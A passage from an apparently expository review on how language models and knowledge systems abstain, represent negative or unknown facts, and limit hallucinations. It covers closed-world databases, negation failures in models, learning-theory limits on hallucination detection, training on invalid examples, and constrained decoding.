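An experiment with images suggests that training can also help a model recognise more unanswerable questions than a gate does. In the preprint *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, a different Zhang (2026) started with a small model already fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. Some test questions had no correct option or did not fit the picture, so the right answer was "none of the above". After further training on such examples, the model abstained correctly on 87% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 74% for a gate.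 But across 5,626 answerable questions, the further training lost 140 answers that the model had previously got right, while the gate lost 8.

The gate was cautious because its threshold was chosen to lose no more than 0.5% of answerable questions. With the default threshold instead, it abstained correctly on 92% of unanswerable questions but lost 298 right answers. On a separate set of pictures, the trained model abstained correctly about 5 percentage points more often than the cautious gate. It lost 4 right answers but corrected 5 wrong ones.

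Training may also work better for long answers. A gate can filter a biography claim by claim, but this takes extra steps. A trained model could leave out a date it would probably get wrong while it writes the rest. The experiments described here used short answers, maths problems or multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether models learn to do this.

A developer can also train a model to abstain and then filter its answers. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B, and the combination was competitive with TAPS, and sometimes better, at low coverage on two datasets. TAPS did better as coverage approached the rate at which the TruthRL model answers without a probe. Adding a filter can only make the system abstain more, because the filter cannot recover an answer that the model never wrote.

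## How can a system store what is false or unknown?

A gate that withholds a doubtful birthday doesn't record what was wrong with it. If someone asks again, the model can produce the same date, and the gate has to catch it again. A system with negative knowledge could store either that the date is wrong or that no source gives the person's birthday.

### Knowing what not to do

Minsky (1994) argued in *Negative Expertise* that much of human competence is knowing what not to do. The expert systems of the time, programs that encoded a specialist's rules, contained almost only positive rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". An expert also needs negative rules, such as "don't walk towards a precipice".

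Minsky suggested dividing a mind into part A, which deals with the outside world, and part B, which observes only A. If A repeats itself or makes no progress, B stops it and makes it try something else. B can do this without understanding what A is working on, much as a gate can use the confidence score of an answer about a birthday without any information about birthdays.

Minsky also described suppressors that keep a bad idea from arising at all. For example, someone leaving a room doesn't consider jumping out of the window. He thought this was more efficient than generating bad options and discarding them. The equivalent in a text generator is removing a token before the software can choose it, instead of checking the finished answer.

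Negative knowledge is hard to study because, as Minsky put it, it "never appears in behavior". Someone who knows that the ice on a lake is thin and someone who has no reason to cross it both stay on the shore. If Minsky was right that most of this inhibition is unconscious, asking experts doesn't help much either. Likewise, a chatbot that doesn't name 3 July as a birthday may have information against that date, or it may have picked another one. A tester has to ask about 3 July directly to find out. Minsky's essay contains no measurements, so his suggestion that people may store more counterexamples than examples remains a conjecture.

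### What a missing entry means

Every database needs a convention for facts that it doesn't contain. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) described two. Under the open-world assumption, the system accepts only answers that it can prove from its stored facts and rules, so a missing fact is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, if the system can't prove a statement, it concludes that it is false, an inference called negation as failure.

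The closed-world assumption works well for complete lists. If an airline's timetable shows no flight at nine o'clock, there is no such flight. The assumption works badly for a stranger's birthday, because a closed-world database without the date would return "no" to "Was she born on 3 July?" and to the same question about every other day. Each "no" is probably right, but one of them must be wrong. If the database also contains a rule that everyone has a birthday, its conclusions contradict each other.

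Systems assume that their knowledge is complete because positive facts and simple if-then rules never imply that anything is false, as the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains. Without this assumption, such a system could never answer "no". A system can instead store negative statements explicitly. According to the survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), this is necessary in open-world settings. Pan and Wang (2025) report in *Three Kinds of Negation in Knowledge and Their Mathematical Foundations* that logicians make a similar distinction. Strong negation means that a statement is explicitly false, and weak negation means only that it is not true.

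A database that answers questions about birthdays needs at least four states. The table shows them for an invented researcher.

| State | What the database holds | Reply to "When is the birthday?" |
|---|---|---|
| Known true | Born on 12 October | "12 October" |
| Known false | Not born on 3 July | "Not 3 July, but I don't have the date" |
| Known to have no value | The name is a pseudonym for a research group | "There is no birthday" |
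| Unknown | Nothing | "I don't know" |

A database of positive facts can represent only two of these states. They are "true" and "false" under the closed-world assumption, and "true" and "unknown" under the open-world assumption.

Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, lets editors record that a property has no value or an unknown value. Elizabeth I of England has "no value" for children, meaning that she had none. Shakespeare has an "unknown value" for his date of birth, meaning that the information has not survived. A system that finds this entry can stop searching, whereas an empty field may only mean that no editor has filled it in. Documentation from Wikimedia, which runs Wikidata, lists three kinds of entry (a specific value, some unknown value and no value), none of which marks a particular date as wrong.

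DataCite, which sets standards for describing research data, has codes for more specific reasons why a value is missing, including "known to be unknown", "not applicable", "suppressed intentionally" and "to be assigned or announced later". The reason matters to the user because a date that will be announced later is worth asking about again, while a system should refuse to give a suppressed date on privacy grounds, even if it could find it.

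### Choosing which falsehoods to store

A birthday has 364 wrong dates, and storing them all is pointless if the database can store the right one. For everyday facts, the number of false statements is practically unlimited, so researchers have tried to automatically generate useful negative statements for commonsense knowledge bases, which hold statements such as "gorillas live in forests".

*NegatER* (Safavi, Zhu and Koutra, 2021) requires a negative statement to be grammatical, on topic and informative for some task. "Making coffee involves dropping the mug" qualifies because acting on it would defeat the purpose of making coffee. The method trains the language model BERT to distinguish statements in the knowledge base from randomly altered ones. It then replaces one phrase in each true statement with phrases of similar meaning and discards any result that is already in the knowledge base.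 This left about 570,000 candidate negative statements.

The method ranks the candidates in one of two ways. One ranks the statements that BERT classifies as false, starting with those it rates most plausible. The other calculates how much BERT's parameters would have to change for it to classify a statement as true, and puts the statements that require the largest changes first.

The researchers used the top candidates as false examples to train a classifier, and tested it on statements that people had marked as true or false. BERT reached 77.0% accuracy with the plausibility ranking and 75.6% with random false examples. Unranked candidates were no better than random ones.

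The gain is small, and many of the "negative" statements were not false. Human judges rated only 59% of a sample from the parameter-change ranking as never true, and only 41% from the plausibility ranking. The rest included statements that are sometimes true, such as that people have a bath to refresh themselves, or even mostly true, such as that comforting someone involves talking with them. For random statements the figure was 75%, because nonsense is almost always false. The statements that look most useful are close to the truth, so they are also more likely to be true and merely missing.

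Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), in *UnCommonSense*, point out a further weakness. NegatER can replace "horse" in "a horse is an expensive pet" with "horse riding", which is close in meaning but an activity and so could never be a pet. Their own method makes a local closed-world assumption, treating the knowledge base as complete only for properties that similar things have. Their example is the elephant:

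1. The software finds comparable animals, here the tiger, lion and horse.
2. It collects everything the knowledge base records about those animals but not about elephants, such as "can jump", "has hoof", "eat grass" and "is big animal". Each becomes a candidate negation.
3. It removes candidates that resemble known facts. "Is big animal" goes because it is close in meaning to "is largest land animal".
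4. It asks BERT to fill in the missing animal in "... eat grass". "Elephants" is the 76th most likely word, so the software drops the candidate. It also drops phrases that apply to too many things, such as "is amazing".
5. It ranks the rest by how many of the comparable animals have the property. Tigers and horses can jump and lions can leap, so "elephants cannot jump" comes first.

The fourth step shows how much a check can depend on its cutoff. The example counts a word if it is among BERT's top 100 predictions, but the experiments used the top 50. With a cutoff of 50, this check would have kept the false claim that elephants do not eat grass.

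Crowd workers judged the two highest-ranked negations for each of 200 concepts. The table shows how many negations were wrong because the denied statement was true, and how interesting the valid ones were on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Wrongly denied a true statement | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Treating every missing statement as false | 7% | 0.07 |
| UnCommonSense | 25% | 0.50 |
| NegatER, parameter-change ranking | 26% | 0.29 |
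| UnCommonSense without plausibility checks | 49% | 0.38 |
| GPT-3 completing negative sentences | 63% | 0.30 |

The simple closed-world method has the lowest error rate because it mostly produces statements such as "rabbits are not related to bribery". UnCommonSense produces much more interesting negations, but a quarter of its best ones are wrong.

That error rate matters if a system uses the negations to rule out answers. In a test on 100 multiple-choice questions, UnCommonSense eliminated 108 of the 400 wrong options (27%), more than any other method except the crude closed-world one, but it also eliminated 22 of the 100 right answers (22%). The difference between those rates is small enough to be due to chance. NegatER removed right answers at a slightly higher rate than wrong ones. A system that answers questions from these lists would need to treat each entry as a reason to doubt an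 answer, not as proof that the answer is wrong.

### Language models and negative facts

Language models learn from text, which rarely includes facts such as "lions do not live in the ocean". *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models learn such facts anyway, using 4,000 everyday statements, half of them false. In one task, models answered yes-or-no questions such as "do lions live in the ocean?" In the other, they wrote a short, factual sentence from keywords such as "lion, located at, ocean", which need a negation to make a correct sentence.

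The table shows the results when the prompt included ten worked examples.

| Model | False facts: right yes-or-no answers | False facts: right sentences | True facts: right sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B) | 81% | 28% | 98% |
| InstructGPT (002) | 85% | 61% | 89% |
| Codex | 82% | 69% | 93% |
| ChatGPT | 86% | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-3 | 67% | 80% | 31% |

Every model except GPT-3 did better on false facts when answering questions than when writing sentences. A model could answer that lions do not live in the ocean and still write that they do. Chen and colleagues call this a "belief conflict". GPT-3 did better on the sentences only because, with ten examples, it added negations to most of them, including those about true facts. With only two examples, it also did better on the questions.

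The keywords might have confused the models, so the researchers also used them in the yes-or-no task. Accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points. A model may still reasonably take keywords as a request for a sentence that connects them, because people seldom supply keywords to have the connection denied. But half of the examples in the prompt were negative, which should have corrected that impression.

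Two causes of the models' errors on false facts have good support. Three of the best models did worse on false facts whose keywords often occur together in ordinary text, such as "worms" and "birds", which led to "worms can eat birds". The models also wrote more negations when the prompt contained more negative examples, which suggests they had seen too few in training. When Codex was given two examples and wrote out its reasoning first, its accuracy rose from 38% to 57% on false facts but fell from 97% to 87% on true ones.

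These models are now old, and the gap had already narrowed to 7 points in ChatGPT. The experiment is still a useful warning about testing, because a model can answer questions about negative facts correctly and yet contradict those facts in its own writing.

### How a model processes "not"

A model may also be given a negative fact in its prompt, but it then has to process the word "not" correctly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with and without the "not". They compared the models' scores for two possible next words, one right for each version. The models scored the right word higher in 92% to 97% of the prompts without "not", but in only 45% to 58% of the prompts with it.

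The researchers also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding "not" shifts the scores in the right direction, and found that it was between 95% and 98%. Suppose the score for "frog" is 5 points above the score for "dog" without "not" and 1 point above it with "not". "Frog" goes from 148 times as probable as "dog" to less than three times as probable, but it is still the more probable answer. Any shift in the right direction counts, however small, so high sensitivity doesn't show that a model fully represents what "not an amphibian" means.

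To find the cause of the errors, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention heads in the later layers, so the heads could no longer bring in information from earlier words in the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, to between 64% and 69%. The researchers conclude that some of these heads promote words that often accompany "amphibian", whether or not "not" comes before it. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model from the same results. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so this shortcut is only part of the problem.

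In Llama 3.1 8B, early layers copy information about "not" to the word it negates. Attention heads around layer 14 then carry a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. Disabling these heads sharply lowered accuracy, while disabling those around layer 17 raised it.

The representation mostly works by promoting alternatives. For example, "not gas" raises the score for "solid", and "not in Asia" raises the score for "America". A language model judge found such alternatives for more than 80% of prompts, but found the negated idea suppressed in only about 30%. The test was lenient, since a prompt counted if one related word appeared among the top ten in any of nine layers.

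Chen and colleagues tested whether models add a negation that the prompt doesn't contain, while Zhou and colleagues tested whether models respond correctly to a negation in the prompt. In both studies, the model has information that should rule out the wrong answer, but it often follows a familiar pairing of words instead. The same attention heads could cause both errors, though neither study tested this.

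Sentences in the prompt may be an unreliable way to store negative knowledge. "The birthday is not 3 July" rules out the date but also places it next to the person's name. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which "not X" made X more accessible to a model. Software that compares the finished answer with a list of excluded dates avoids this problem.

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, propose calculating the probability of a negation separately. The model estimates the probability p of the positive statement, and an algorithm assigns 1 − p to its negation. If "she was born on 3 July" has a probability of 2%, "she was not born on 3 July" gets 98%. They call a continuation admissible only if its probability follows rules of this kind. The approach needs no negative training data, and they report accuracy gains of 13% and 91% on two tests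 of whether one sentence follows from another. However, an error in p carries over to the negation. If a model assigns 90% to "Obama was born in Chicago", the true statement that he was not born there gets 10%.

They also offer a proof that ordinary language models must make logical errors. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but a model also gives some probability to every other string, so the two sum to less than 1. The proof treats the probability of writing a sentence as a degree of belief in it. But a sentence can be certainly true and still be unlikely to come next, so the proof is better read as a warning against interpreting string probabilities as beliefs.

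### Certificates of ignorance

A system could also record what it is missing each time it declines. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, a workshop paper, trains a model to reply with a form instead of an answer. The form uses JSON, a standard text format that other software can read, and has four fields:

- "missing_intersection" describes the gap in knowledge.
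- "required_concepts" lists the ideas needed to fill it.
- "retrieval_query" gives a search that might help.
- "confidence_of_ignorance" is a number from 0 to 1.

For the birthday question, the form could state that the date of birth is missing and suggest searching for it. That would be more useful than "I don't know", for the same reason that Wikidata's "unknown value" is more useful than an empty field.

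Sahoo prompted Qwen3-14B to create 7,347 questions, each combining two fields such as biology and economics, and then trained the same model to write certificates for them. The reward was

R = 0.5 · overlap + 0.3 · min(1, n/3) + 0.2 · valid

Here overlap measures how closely the search query's wording matches a reference list of concepts, n is the number of concepts listed, and valid is 1 if the form is valid JSON. Invalid forms get no reward.

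A certificate that lists three concepts in valid JSON earns 0.5 out of 1, even if the concepts are irrelevant. On 735 held-out questions, the average overlap was 0.178, which would add about 0.09. Roughly 85% of a typical certificate's reward would therefore come from its format and the number of concepts. The confidence field doesn't affect the reward, so the formula doesn't train the model to report its ignorance accurately.

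The headline results have the same weakness. The model produced valid JSON 99.46% of the time and scored 0.967 for specificity, but the specificity score only counts concepts, up to four. In a 100-question comparison, overlap with reference concepts rose from 0.0421 before training to 0.0436 after. Sahoo describes this as a 3.6% improvement, but the score rose on only 27 of the questions.

A separate classifier labelled material as known, partly known or unknown based on how much the model's answers varied when the question was rephrased. It was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On average, it gave the trained model's outputs a 0.389 probability of being "unknown". Sahoo takes this as a sign that training shifted the model's behaviour, but gives no figure for the untrained model.

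None of this shows that the model recognises its own ignorance. All the questions used to train and evaluate the certificates were meant to be unanswerable, so a model that fills in the form for every question, including ones it could answer, would do just as well. The paper also doesn't check whether the model could answer the questions. A better test would mix in questions the model usually gets right and see whether it answers those and reports higher confidence that it doesn't know the answers to the others. It would also run the suggested searches to see whether they lead to correct answers, which Sahoo leaves to future work.

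## Why do systems need examples of what is wrong?

Sahoo's model trained only on questions that were meant to be unanswerable, so it had no answerable questions to contrast them with. Pretraining, however, lacks negative examples, which are training items explicitly marked as wrong or invalid. The text may contain falsehoods, but they aren't labelled. Since the 1960s, learning theorists have studied what a learner can work out from correct examples alone, and recent papers apply their results to hallucination.

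### Learning from correct examples alone

In 1967, E. Mark Gold described language learning as a game. A language here is any set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one and shows the learner its strings one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds "in the limit" if it names the right language from some point on. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) relates the setting to childhood, when people hear many valid sentences and few invalid ones. Gold's learner sees no invalid strings at all and never finds out whether a guess was right.

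Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) and every set that runs from 1 to some number n. If the opponent shows 3, 1 and 7, the learner can rule out every set that stops before 7, but it can't rule out the sets that stop at 7 or later, or the set of all whole numbers. A correct example can show that a candidate is too small, but never that it is too large. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) calls this obstacle "one-sidedness".

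In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a learner can identify every language in a collection from correct examples alone. Each candidate language needs a tell-tale, a finite set of its own strings that no smaller candidate inside it also contains. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and every set of whole numbers from 1 to n. The number 7 is a tell-tale for the set from 1 to 7, because any candidate that includes 7 also includes 1 to 6. The set of all positive whole numbers has no tell-tale, because if m is the largest number in a finite sample, the set from 1 to m is a smaller candidate that contains the whole sample. Therefore, no learner can identify every language in this collection from correct examples alone.

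Some infinite collections meet the condition. If the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the learner can name the multiples of the smallest number it has seen so far. But many basic collections don't meet it. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that identification is impossible even for the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

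### Can a detector learn from true statements?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) turned Gold's game into a test of hallucination detectors. The secret language K contains every true statement, and each candidate language describes one way the world might be. The set G contains everything the model can output, and the model hallucinates if G includes anything outside K. At each step, the detector sees one more true statement, checks whether the model can output particular statements, and reports whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its reports are right from some point on.

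They proved that a detector can succeed on a collection exactly when a learner can identify the languages in it. The whole-number example shows why detection fails otherwise. Suppose the model can output every whole number. If all whole numbers are true, it never hallucinates, but if only the numbers from 1 to n are true, it does. The opponent can defeat any detector as follows:

1. Show the number 1 repeatedly until the detector reports a hallucination.
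2. Show the number 2 repeatedly until the detector reports a hallucination again.
3. Continue in the same way with 3, 4 and so on.

If the detector stops reporting hallucinations at some number n, the opponent keeps showing n for ever. The true set is then the numbers from 1 to n. The detector has seen all of them, but every later report that the model doesn't hallucinate is wrong. If the detector never stops, the opponent works through all the whole numbers. They are then all true, so the model never hallucinates and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. Checking the model's possible outputs doesn't help, because it can output every number in both cases. The opponent can simulate the detector in advance, so it can choose the true set before the game starts.

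Now suppose the opponent has to show every whole number, each labelled "true" or "false". The detector reports a hallucination once it has seen a number labelled "false" that the model can output. If only the numbers 1 to 7 are true, 8 eventually appears with the label "false". The model can output 8, so from then on the detector correctly reports a hallucination. If all whole numbers are true, no "false" label ever appears, and the detector correctly reports no hallucination from the start.

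Karbasi and colleagues proved that this rule works for every countable collection, meaning any whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule ignores the true statements and doesn't need the list of candidates. But only a report of hallucination is final. Even after a million numbers labelled true, the next one could be false, so the detector can never certify that a model is free of errors.

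The general proof shows that, when the only examples are true statements, detecting hallucinations is possible exactly when identifying the language is possible. If a method can identify the language, a detector can take the method's current guess, check more and more statements, and report a hallucination if the model can output one outside the guess. Conversely, a learner with a working detector could identify the language by running the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model's set of outputs. True examples rule out candidates that lack something true, and the detector rules out candidates that include something false. The learner picks the first candidate on its list that passes both tests.

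Karbasi and colleagues also use the collection of sets of multiples, one set for each whole number, as an example where detection is impossible. This appears to be a mistake, since the collection meets Angluin's condition, but the theorem doesn't depend on this example.

### Producing true statements is easier than checking them

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed the learner's task from naming the language to producing new strings from it. They proved that a learner can do this from correct examples alone for every countable collection of infinite languages.

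A small change to the whole-number example shows how much easier this is. If every candidate also includes all the negative whole numbers, the learner still can't identify the language, but it can output −1, −2, −3 and so on, skipping any the opponent has already shown, without ever making a mistake.

Most collections have no shared safe part like this. The learner could pick the first candidate on its list that fits the examples, but *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that the learner would get stuck if that candidate contains the true language plus other strings. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, which instead looks for candidates that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that fits. At each step, the algorithm considers more of the list and outputs a new string from the last such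 candidate. The examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that lacks part of the true language. The true language then qualifies, and any later candidate that qualifies lies inside it. The output is therefore valid even if the algorithm has chosen the wrong language.

The generator loses breadth, which is the share of the true language that it ever produces. In the example with negative numbers, it never outputs a positive number, although some positive numbers always belong to the true language. This loss of breadth also explains why the result is compatible with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues that links generation errors to a valid-or-invalid test. Their theorem concerns models that match their training text, while this generator can ignore most of it.

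A guarantee "in the limit" also sets no bound on how many mistakes the generator makes first. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) count these mistakes in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*. Their generator starts by giving every candidate language the same weight. It scores each new string by the total weight of the candidates that contain it, and outputs the string with the highest score. When the opponent shows a true string, the generator drops the candidates that lack it and doubles the weight of any remaining candidate that lacked the generator's last output. Each mistake therefore doubles the weight of the true language, but the total weight never rises. With 1,000 candidates, the true language's weight can double at most nine times before it would exceed the total, so the generator makes at most nine mistakes.

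On an infinite list, the maximum number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the true language's position in the list. Limiting mistakes trades off against speed, because any algorithm that meets earlier guarantees on when the last mistake occurs must make a number of mistakes proportional to that position.

*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that when the opponent withholds part of the language, letting a generator make mistakes for ever at a limited rate can greatly increase its breadth. For example, a generator that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes ten mistakes in its first 1,024 outputs and twenty in its first million or so. When the examples cover 10% of the language and errors must eventually stop, the best known guarantee is a breadth of 5%. As coverage shrinks towards zero, so does that guarantee,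 but if increasingly rare errors can continue for ever, the breadth can approach 100%.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) constructed, for any error rate above zero, a collection of languages that a generator can handle at that rate but not at a lower one. In another collection, an opponent can prevent any given algorithm from producing a single correct string. These collections are all uncountable, meaning that even an infinite numbered list couldn't include all their members. The languages that computer programs can recognise are countable, so these results don't impose a minimum error rate on models of such languages.

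### Asking about the model's own outputs

Labelling every possible statement to obtain negative examples is unrealistic. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) instead uses an oracle, a procedure that determines whether a given output is invalid. The oracle could be the compiler for formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, or a group of human reviewers for sentences.

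Examples of invalid outputs address a problem that more correct examples can't fix. Training usually maximises the probability that the model assigns to the data, and a model too simple to match the data may have to produce invalid outputs to do this. Suppose valid points form a thin diagonal band, and the model can only spread its outputs evenly over a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. The best fit to the data is the smallest rectangle that contains the whole band, but most points in it are invalid. A small rectangle inside the band would contain only valid points but would leave out most of the data.

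Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm keeps a list of invalid outputs, which starts empty, and repeats three steps:

1. Fit the model that best matches the training data among those that cannot produce anything on the list.
2. Sample outputs from this model and ask the oracle about each one.
3. Return the model if every sample is valid. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the list.

This could go on for a very long time, so the algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds and combines the models it has. It picks the model from a random round and releases its output only if a model from a later round could also produce it. Otherwise, it substitutes an output known to be valid. The later models avoid the invalid outputs already on the list, so this check filters out most invalid outputs. In an extension of the method, Hanneke and colleagues suggest that the substitute could be a dummy symbol,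 which would amount to abstaining.

The combined system may not belong to the original family of models, and this freedom is essential for keeping the number of queries small. Suppose every model in a family outputs 0 half the time and some other number the rest of the time. The training data contain only zeros, and just one of a million other numbers is valid. A learner that must choose a model from this family has to search for the valid number, which takes about half a million queries on average, whereas an unrestricted learner can always output 0. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a restricted learner can need exponentially many queries. Without the restriction, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, and it roughly doubles when the tolerated share of invalid outputs is halved.

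Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs. The 2018 result doesn't answer this for their game, but it suggests that developers need far fewer labels if they accept a small error rate and label what the model produces.

### What the proofs leave open

Karbasi and colleagues' detector gives one verdict on a whole model, which fails if it could produce even one falsehood. Every current chatbot would presumably fail, so the verdict would be of little use. A gate has to identify which answers are wrong, and a verdict on the whole model doesn't do that. For future work, Karbasi and colleagues suggest a looser test of whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a set limit.

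Their model also leaves out prompts, treats every statement as clearly true or false, and assumes error-free examples. They argue that these simplifications strengthen the impossibility result, since real conditions are harder, but by the same reasoning the simplifications weaken the positive result. For birthdays, someone would have to correctly label false dates for everyone the model might be asked about. They also leave open whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

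They describe negative examples as "fundamentally necessary" for detection, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Other kinds of information can also make a language identifiable, which by their own equivalence result makes detection possible. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites work by Peng and colleagues, who let the learner see the steps by which a machine accepts each string. This was enough to identify languages across the standard classes of formal languages. The theorem also rules out only detectors that eventually stop making mistakes. It does not rule out imperfect methods such as semantic entropy, which uses no labelled falsehoods but still ranks many wrong answers below right ones.

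Finally, a guarantee in the limit may take impractically long to apply. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies how many random examples and how much computation a generator needs to come close to the right distribution. With unlimited computation, the number of examples depends on a standard measure of how complex the possible languages are. But under a cryptographic assumption, the paper constructs a collection of languages that no efficient algorithm can learn to generate from, even though finding a language that fits labelled examples is easy.

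### Training on invalid designs

Engineering offers a practical test because software can often check whether a design is valid. In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023) trained models on valid designs and on invalid ones, such as bicycle frames with disconnected tubes. They used generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces examples and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Their discriminator sorts designs into valid, invalid and generated, and the generator learns to produce designs that the discriminator classifies as valid.

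One artificial test used clusters of points with a forbidden zone in the middle of each cluster. The table shows the share of generated points that were invalid, averaged over four training runs.

| Valid training examples | No invalid examples | 1,000 invalid examples | 4,000 invalid examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 4,000 | 11.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 16,000 | 11.9% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

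When a model was trained only on valid examples, using sixteen times as many did not reduce its error rate. A model trained on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid examples produced about a sixth as many invalid points as one trained on 16,000 valid examples alone. In a second artificial test, more valid data cut the error rate from 6.0% to 3.3%, but adding 1,000 invalid examples to 4,000 valid ones cut it to 1.6%.

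Results on twelve engineering tasks were more mixed. The new method produced significantly fewer invalid designs than an ordinary network on eight of them. For car bodies that had to meet crash requirements, the share of invalid designs fell from 4.8% to 3.8%. For bicycle frames, the share was slightly higher with invalid examples than without them, though the difference could be due to chance. For ship hulls, it fell only from 94% to 92%, so a designer would still have to generate about thirteen hulls to get a valid one.

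An older method, which puts invalid and generated designs in the same class, often had lower error rates, cutting them to 1.9% for car bodies and 2.9% for bicycle frames. But its designs tended to be less varied and to match the real range of valid designs less well. Regenwetter and colleagues explain that a cautious model avoids designs near the boundary between valid and invalid, and so misses good ones there. Their own method adds a reward for variety to counter this. The trade-off resembles the one between validity and breadth in the theory.

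Negative examples are easy to collect in this field, because designers who build a collection of valid designs by trial and error can keep the designs they reject. False statements about people or events are harder to label, since a birthday can't be verified with a compiler or geometry check.

### Learning the thing to avoid

Training a model to avoid a text can also teach it the text. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested this with invented passwords on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each password had 16 tokens, drawn from a set of 26.

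Roger first trained the model to write random passwords after the word "regular". He then trained it to make 2,560 specific passwords extremely unlikely after that word, which required it to memorise them. Finally, he trained it to write 95% of these forbidden passwords after the word "reverse". The remaining 128 appeared in training only as passwords to avoid.

After "reverse", the model nevertheless gave the tokens of those 128 passwords a probability of 4.3% each, about 13% above the 3.8% expected by chance. It had apparently learned a general rule for retrieving what it was supposed to avoid. Over 16 tokens, this makes a whole password about seven times as likely as chance, but still far too unlikely to turn up in ordinary sampling.

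The effect was consistent over eight training runs, though Roger measured it at the point in training where it was strongest. It disappeared without the two different prompt words, or if he didn't freeze half of the network while the model memorised the passwords. The experiment shows that such leakage is possible, but not that it is common in chatbots.

Someone who can see the model's token probabilities could extract the information more directly by looking for abnormally unlikely continuations, since the model may have learned to avoid them. If a developer trains a model never to reveal someone's private birthday, for example, the date has to be in the training data. An external list of excluded dates, like the one suggested earlier, avoids the need to train on the date.

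## How can outputs be restricted to admissible ones?

A simple admissibility filter releases a date only if it isn't on an external list of excluded dates. Other filters check whether an output has the required form, passes a test such as compiling, or is supported by evidence. Researchers have thoroughly tested filters that check form, but most filters that check evidence are recent proposals without published measurements.

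### Removing tokens that break a rule

As mentioned earlier, constrained decoding can force a birthday into a form such as "03-07", with the day first. Before each token, a parser (a program that tracks the structure of a text) works out which tokens can still lead to a valid date. After "30-0" it rules out "2", because February never has 30 days. The software sets the probability of every excluded token to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to one again:

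q(v) = p(v) / Σ_w p(w), where w runs over the allowed tokens

The rules usually take the form of a grammar, a formal description of all valid outputs. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) defines grammar-constrained decoding as removing every token that provably leads outside the grammar. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that the method works with any way of picking tokens but requires access to the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI's service did not provide at the time. The method is now part of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models.

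A strict format can prevent abstention. In the invented birthday example, "I don't know" had a probability of 10%. It isn't a valid date, so the parser excludes it, and the model names a date every time. To let the model abstain, developers have to include a value such as "unknown" in the format.

### Why removing tokens changes the answer

Constrained decoding can also change which valid outputs are most likely. Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and its continuations are valid 1% of the time after A and always after B. Without constraints, about 92% of the valid outputs would start with B. Constrained decoding allows both letters, because either can lead to a valid output, so 90% of the outputs start with A.

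If the model instead wrote freely and the software discarded invalid outputs, only about 8% of the remaining outputs would start with A. Valid outputs that start with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.1, so A's share is 0.009/0.109. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states that the masked distribution contains only valid outputs but generally differs from the model's own distribution over them.

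The difference comes from the rescaling. If all the invalid continuations become invalid at the token after A, the allowed tokens there have a combined probability of 1%, and rescaling makes each of them 100 times as likely. Outputs that start with B need no rescaling. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the effect of rescaling a "projection tax". At each step the tax equals −ln α, where α is the total probability of the allowed tokens. It is 0.01 if α is 99% and 4.6 if α is 1%, and it adds up over the text. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) notes that the tax is small when the model already gives valid continuations a high probability. Describing the format in the prompt should therefore reduce it.

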